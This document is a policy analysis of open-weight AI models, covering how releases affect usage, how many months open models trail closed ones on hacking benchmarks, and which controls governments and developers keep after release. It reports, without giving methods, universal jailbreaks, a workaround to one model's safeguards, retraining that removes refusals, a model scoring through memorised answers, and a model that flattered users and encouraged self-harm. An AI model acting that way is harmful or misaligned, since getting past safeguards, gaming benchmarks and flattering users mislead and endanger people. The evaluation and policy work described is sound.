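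American services were already unavailable in China before January 2025, so their absence can't explain why use jumped that month, though it helps explain why the jump happened in China and not in the United States. The timing fits the arrival of a much better free chatbot. Publishing the weights may have helped indirectly, by attracting publicity and by letting partners run the model themselves under a permissive licence, but Microsoft's data doesn't separate that effect from the others. DeepSeek would probably have gained most of the same users if it had kept R1's weights private and still offered the chatbot for free.

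Web traffic supports the view that these users were mostly new. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND study of visits to AI sites from 135 countries, found that Chinese models went from 3% of visits to 13% in two months. During those months, visits to American sites kept rising steadily and other Chinese chatbots kept growing. Chinese models passed 20% of visits in 11 countries, with the largest gains in developing countries and in those with close ties to China. Much of the worldwide gain didn't last, and by August 2025 American models again had about 93% of visits.

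### How much use depends on price

Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. This lower price might increase total use even where closed models are available. How much depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which use changes when the price changes by 1%.

Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relationship between the prices of models on OpenRouter and their token counts. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.05 to −0.07. If price cuts actually had this effect, a 90% cut would raise use by 12 to 17%, and most of open models' traffic would come from something other than new demand created by low prices.

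That estimate is almost certainly too low. The best models are both expensive and popular, so a simple comparison across models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues instead compared hosts selling the same open-weight model on the same day and found an elasticity of −1.11, which implies that a 90% price cut would multiply use about thirteenfold. But this figure overstates added use because it includes customers who switched hosts and would have used the model anyway. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market to respond substantially less in the short run, though companies may find more uses for cheap AI over several years.

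The increase in use could be anywhere from small to very large, a range too wide to settle the question. Cases where use grew without a fall in average prices are more informative. Token volume on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, while the average price customers paid stayed roughly constant over the year. On Vercel's gateway, tokens grew 29% in June 2026 at a flat average price. Models were improving, so the price of a given level of ability was still falling, but much of the growth seems to come from what models can do.

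Competition between hosts seems to have pushed down the prices of open-weight models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight model prices, weighted by use, changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models, and the trend was downward.

Open release could also increase the use of closed models by forcing their prices down. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which people who get little value from AI take the cheap open alternative, people who get a lot stay with premium models, and the closed developer cuts prices for those in between. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin also find, in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, that open competition changes both who buys and how much they use. Closed developers have shown little sign so far of cutting the prices of their best models. They mostly kept launch prices unchanged in 2025, and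 the price of closed frontier tokens on Vercel's gateway rose by about 12% in June 2026. OpenAI does compete on cheap models. Its cheapest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-Nano, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on the gateway in July. GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the gateway's average price, which is still well over twice the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but some of V4 Flash's customers would surely use it if V4 Flash were unavailable.

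### Most people came to AI through closed products

ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has not published, reached a million users five days after its launch in November 2022 and 400 million by February 2025. Monthly visits to the main AI sites rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. Given the American share at the end of that period, American services must have received at least nine-tenths of the added visits. A few of those services run on open-weight models, as Meta's did, but the largest do not.

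Countries have also made large gains in AI use without DeepSeek. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose by 4.8 percentage points in the second half of 2025, more than in any other country. Microsoft credits government policy, OpenAI's improvements in Korean, and a fashion for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT. The ten countries with the largest gains were all rich. Although DeepSeek had been free for most of a year by then, use in poorer countries did not catch up. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South and from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North, a relative increase of just under 8% in both.

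An open release changes very little for an ordinary person in a country where ChatGPT is available, in large part because closed chatbots have free versions. Wang and Siler-Evans note that Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but that the difference doesn't affect most users because they don't pay for either.

### Where publishing weights probably adds use

The case that open release adds users is strongest for people whom closed developers can't or won't serve. Governments may block a service or forbid its export, as the United States did when it cut off Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. DeepSeek's free chatbot could be cut off in the same way, but copies of its published weights would keep working.

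Organisations that must keep their data on their own computers are another likely source of new use. A hospital or defence ministry that can't send records to an outside company can still run a downloaded model. The group is smaller than it first appears, because some can buy closed models through a cloud provider they already trust. Usage data captures almost none of this use, so the argument rests on what the weights make possible rather than on a count of users.

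The evidence on whether open release adds poorer users is mixed. Developers who pay by the token can build things on DeepSeek that would lose money on Claude, and some of that use would not exist otherwise. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier for individuals in the least connected countries is internet access, not a lack of demand. In the 15 countries they studied with the lowest internet coverage, 9% of working-age people used AI, but 23% of those online did, slightly above the average elsewhere. Cheaper tokens don't help people without a connection, though a small model that runs offline might if they have a computer.

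In rich countries with free chatbots and many competing services, there is little reason to think open release adds users, and most businesses that adopt an open-weight model there have probably used a closed one first. Open weights may therefore have only a modest effect on the total number of AI users. They could still matter to Claim A, because they are available to people closed developers won't serve, including those banned for misuse.

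## How many months open models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers test different skills and measure the lag differently. People whom closed developers won't serve have to wait out this lag before an open-weight model can do the same work.

### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract one release date from the other:

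lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The lag doesn't show how far the closed labs had moved on in the meantime. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model by then, scored 60.

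Scores have a margin of error, so researchers must decide what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then randomly resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculating every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. By that generous rule, the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. If the open model's main score must be higher, the average lag for the same models and test results is six months.

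Researchers also differ in when they measure the lag. The formula above measures it on the day the open model is released, while Epoch measures it on every day in the period and takes the average. The average is higher because the lag grows until a better open model comes out. If a new open model arrives every two months, always four months behind, the lag climbs from four months to six before each release and averages five. The release-day figure is the better guide to how long defenders had to prepare.

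The choice of test can matter more than either of these. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a high-school mathematics test and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. The open model shows no lag on that test, but only because both models are close to full marks. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

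CAISI has kept PortBench private, so developers can't have trained their models on its questions. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Epoch's four-month estimate also leaves out closed models with too few public results. The estimate may be too low for both reasons.

### The British study of July 2026

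The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI picked them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suited someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

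At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. AISI judged V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro. These matches are loose, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, places V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is more than eight months older than V4-Pro. But when AISI checked its choice of closed models on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens each, the matches stayed the same.

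The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. It finished at about the same point as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

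AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2, which trailed closed models by 4 months on the narrow tasks and 7 months on the ranges. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by more than 7 months on one range, The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models for hacking.

AISI treats the ranges, which are simulated networks, as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. No one defends the networks, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

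The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its costs may have differed. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

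In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. It has not published those tests, so outsiders can't check whether the two ranges are fully comparable. AISI thinks the new study slightly underestimates the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. AISI also warns against applying the result to skills other than hacking. It declined to predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

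### One model, five answers

The American assessment of GLM-5.2, by CAISI, matched the British one on hacking but found a longer lag overall. It rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

CAISI combined the tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

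probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so models that took different tests can be compared. The overall rating used results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. But each model gets a single number, so one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long programming jobs can get the same rating as one that is fairly good at both.

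GLM-5.2's lag therefore depends on who measured it and with what:

| Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

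Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Both can be true, because standard benchmarks are public and consist mostly of short, well-defined problems.

In the table, lags are shorter on public tests and single skills, and longer on private tests and long jobs. Other results from this autumn mostly fit this pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis, where the best closed models did well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. One exception is GLM-5.3, which is only about two months newer than Fable 5 and,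 KrASIA reports, ranked second only to it on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a large gap but doesn't give a lag in months. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns more credit the more control the exploit gives. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their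 own choosing, on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. K3 is well behind on average, but it is much closer if an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

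K3 was nearly level with closed models on general benchmarks but far behind on exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a model trained on Claude's answers would therefore see few examples of advanced hacking, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but unable to solve any task in the hardest set.

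Less than a month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on hacking tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, the model no longer trailed closed ones on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. It scored 84.5%, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that this was higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives a slightly lower score, 83.8%, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

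noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's skills. If so, a developer can close much of a gap in one skill within about two months, without repeating the most expensive part of training.

Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, but outside tests support Z.ai's ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.3, which is equivalent to about 8.70 points out of 16. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an October test by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute's first attempt gave GLM-5.3 0.61 points, below GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings for how the software handled the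 model's earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34, or 52%. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task.

In the same retest, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 and Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the top level of control on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The comparison with Opus isn't quite even, because the institute changed the settings only for the GLM models. In the first test, a small software fault made the most capable open-weight hacking model look nearly useless, though someone who ran it with better settings would have discovered what it could do. Any other low score in this field could be misleading for a similar reason.

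In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a little above the later results for GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Japan. No other closed model in those tests got past 41%. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so the lag on this benchmark is a little over four months. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The lag is about two months if counted from Fable 5, which Anthropic released to customers in June.

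High scores can also mislead. ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and all its flaws are public, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Irregular found signs of this in a separate test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Closed models do this too, but an open model released months later may have had more of the published answers in its training data, which would make its lag look shorter than it is.

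Irregular's tests of longer attacks suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) is the latest estimate that covers many hacking benchmarks. It puts GLM-5.3 at 160 on a hacking version of Epoch's index. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165 in April. Epoch counted the six to seven months back from October. When GLM-5.3 was released in August, the first closed models to score higher were only four to five months old, which is closer to the two to four months on ExploitBench. Some of the scores rest on just a few tests, so the difference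 between 160 and 162 may mean nothing.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

By AISI's figures, open models' lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. By Epoch's, their average lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. They find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the first closed model. They argue that a closed lab leaps ahead with a new method, other labs work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next leap.

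This is compatible with Epoch's result, because the first closed model of an era is a fixed target, while the newest closed models keep improving. Open developers can match that first model sooner in each era and still be four months behind the leader. The trend is also based on only three eras, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective.

The best recent test of the lag was Mythos Preview's jump in capability in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to it on exploit development in about four months, which suggests that open developers can copy more than gradual improvements. By October, however, two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

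### What a shorter lag means for preparation

The lag matters to Claim A because it largely sets the preparation window, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose a protective measure takes G months, starting on the day the closed model comes out, and the lag is L months. Then

exposed period = G − L, or zero if L is longer than G

Suppose replacing vulnerable equipment across a hospital system takes nine months. With a lag of eight months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, the hospitals are exposed for one month. With a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the range for 2026, they are exposed for 3.5 months. Shortening the lag by less than a third makes the exposed period three and a half times as long.

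The effect depends heavily on how long the measure takes:

| Time the measure takes | Exposed period with a lag of 8 months | Exposed period with a lag of 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | none |
| 9 months | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 18.5 months |

If the lag between closed and open models shrinks, the people with the most to lose are those whose work takes about as long as the lag. A software company that can fix its product in four months is still safe as long as the lag stays longer than that. A law that takes two years to pass is already late if the lag is under two years, and a shorter lag makes it only slightly later.

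The formula assumes that preparation starts at once, but someone has to notice the problem first, and each month of delay adds a month to the exposed period. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had been out since August, and the institute published new findings on 30 October.

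Nobody knows the lag in advance. A defender who planned around GLM-5.2 or K3 in July would have expected a longer lag than GLM-5.3's. The shortest plausible lag in the relevant skill is more useful for planning than an average across all skills.

However, not every attacker can run the largest models on their own computer, even after a release. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best closed models within a year. Protection also builds up gradually, so if the hospitals replace their most exposed equipment first, the first month of work protects them more than the last.

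The formula also treats the months before the open release as safe, although some attackers will already be misusing closed models. The more such attackers there are, the less risk the open release adds. But in the American tests and the joint evaluation of K3, the testers switched off the closed models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so they tested a version that ordinary customers never had. For people who can't get past the filters, an open model of equal ability may be the first one that will help them.

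Early access gives defenders more time before open models catch up, but only if they are among those selected. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing more than four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from the resulting fixes, but they could not search their own systems with a model of that strength until Fable 5 was released, about two months before GLM-5.3.

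## What governments and developers can still control after release

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because the model ran only on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that choice, along with most of its options for responding if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Governments lose less control, because they can still regulate the companies that host the model, control the supply of chips and prosecute people who use the model to commit crimes. But their rules for AI developers are new and only partly cover open-weight models.

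### Controls that end with publication

Most of a closed developer's safety measures work because every request passes through servers it controls. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why these measures fail once people have their own copies:

| Control | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can watch all use | Each host can watch its own customers, and nobody can watch private machines |
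| Account bans | A ban cuts the user off | A banned user can go to another host or run a copy |
| Outer filters | The developer applies them to all traffic | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Updated safeguards | A fix reaches all users at once | A fix reaches only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The model stops working for everyone | Official downloads stop, but existing copies keep working |

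A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are released, but Casper and colleagues think users can undo them in any model with enough retraining, so developers can only hope to make that retraining laborious.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If testers had found the same problems in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

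Losing these controls matters most if the developer expects some attacks to succeed, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy of making attacks on the safeguards narrow or difficult and monitoring use to catch those that work. The company kept customers' data for 30 days to study these attacks. An open-weight developer can also try to make attacks narrow or difficult, but it cannot monitor how the model is used on other people's machines.

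Closed developers don't always use their controls well. When Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. xAI and Google can patch their models, but only after they learn of a weakness.

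### What a developer can do before publishing

An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before release. Ordinary tests measure how a model behaves as released. For an open model, testers should also modify it as an attacker would and measure what it can do then, which Casper and colleagues call a tampering evaluation. A model that refuses every dangerous request in ordinary tests may comply after it has been modified.

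Developers can also remove the most dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This should last longer than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to teach it the missing material rather than just get around its refusals. One filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filters of this kind have greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. Another team found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss, and developers publish so little about what they remove that it is hard to say why the results differ.

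Filtering is less promising for hacking, because finding and repairing a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at exploiting them rose much further than the company had intended.

A third option is to sell access to the model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer has every control in the table and can still decide not to publish the weights. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was different because each stage published another set of weights that OpenAI could not recall.

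### What governments can still reach

The largest open models are hard to run at home, which gives governments some influence through hosting companies. Even GLM-5.3, which is much smaller than K3, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the German site KIberblick. Most of its users will therefore go through a host, and a government can require hosts on its territory to identify their customers and screen requests. China already closely regulates AI services within the country, mostly to control political content. But customers can use a host abroad, and a company or a well-funded criminal group can afford a machine with that much memory.

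The safety review in GLM-5.3's licence is a small duty of this kind. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that it applies only to organisations with more than $10 billion in revenue that want to offer the model as a service. It therefore covers the big cloud companies but not small hosts, which may lack the safety staff that the big companies presumably already have.

Chip and cloud rules can make future models slower and more expensive to train, but they don't affect models people have already downloaded. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double,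 to a year or more, if it loses all overseas computing power.

Chip shortages may also encourage open releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users and train new models on the chips they have. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the model on their own chips. A rule that makes chips scarcer could therefore reduce the number of Chinese models but give start-ups a stronger reason to publish each one.

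Ordinary criminal law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer, whichever AI model they used. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. Attackers who run a private copy of a model are hard to find, because they don't leave the developer an account and a record of requests as users of a closed service do.

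### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that applies to open-weight models. It covers general-purpose models, which in practice means most models that produce language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out three dates:

- From 2 August 2025, developers had to comply when they put a new model on the EU market.
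- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the duties, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027, developers must bring models from before August 2025 into line.

The AI Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change the August 2026 date (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The duties also apply to companies outside the EU, and offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market there.

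Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers are also exempt from appointing an EU representative. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model without payment. GLM-5.2's permissive MIT licence probably qualifies, but K3's probably doesn't because it sets conditions for companies that sell access.

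A developer loses the exemption altogether if its model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities match those of the most advanced models. It then has to test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, and a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token:

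10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

That is 30 times as much text as Meta used to train the largest of its first Llama models. A developer could plausibly train a strong open-weight model on less text and stay under the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model because of what it can do.

If a developer breaks the AI Act's rules, the European Commission can demand access to the model, order the developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also lists the power to have a developer withdraw or recall a model. This could take a closed model offline within hours. If the model is open, the Commission could get the official download removed, but the copies would remain. The power to order a withdrawal or recall is therefore useful mainly as a threat before publication, and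 mainly against developers with business to lose in Europe.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, is small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only when those aren't enough.

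### The American and Chinese rules

The United States has a voluntary review of models before release. The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model.

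The White House finished its AI vetting framework in August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would not apply to open-weight models. On the same day, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies that the framework might cover these models later. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

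An exemption for open models made some sense in early August, when the best of them were well behind at writing exploits. But GLM-5.3 arrived ten days after officials presented the framework to companies, and did about as well as Mythos Preview on one exploit test. A threshold based on ability alone would have covered open models automatically once they were capable enough.

China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for unexpected behaviour. They do little to protect people in other countries from attackers who use a downloaded Chinese model.

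The Chinese government could stop a release much faster than the EU could. Webster has no doubt that it can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as unacceptable risks. Officials also had reasons to allow these releases. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups attract money and talent, and undercut expensive American rivals. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and then immediately for security and control.

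Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to use to reach people. A cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to end it. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), thinks China may decide that open-weight models are too dangerous to release as they approach Mythos's abilities.

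### Comparing the clocks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The gaps were 34 and 28 days. The official processes range from much faster than that to much slower:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Notifying the EU of a model that reaches the systemic-risk threshold | at most 2 weeks |
| US government access before trusted partners get the model | up to 30 days |
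| CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.3 | 34 days after launch, 20 days after the weights |
| Designing the US framework | about 2 months |
| Gaining power to enforce the EU duties | 12 months after they began |
| Bringing older models under the EU duties | 24 months after they began |

DeepSeek released V4, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released K3 during the year when the EU's duties on developers applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. That supports the second step of Claim A, that open models spread faster than law and safeguards adapt. But a legislature doesn't have to pass a new law for every model. Once a law is in force, keeping up depends on how quickly officials can apply it to the next release. GLM-5.3 came out 12 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

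CAISI took about a month to assess GLM-5.3, roughly the time between major launches, so by this measure governments are not hopelessly slow. But its results came too late to affect the release because Z.ai had already published the weights. If the test had started a month earlier, it would have helped the people deciding whether to publish. For open models, testing before the weights are published matters more than testing quickly. The British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, which shows that this is possible even with a Chinese developer.

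### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict particular AI models, and a Chinese competitor took advantage within a day. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* calls the directive the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

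The government didn't explain the danger in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. This account comes from Anthropic, which had just lost its best product, and the government has not published a full account of its own. Three days later, about 100 security specialists sided with Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

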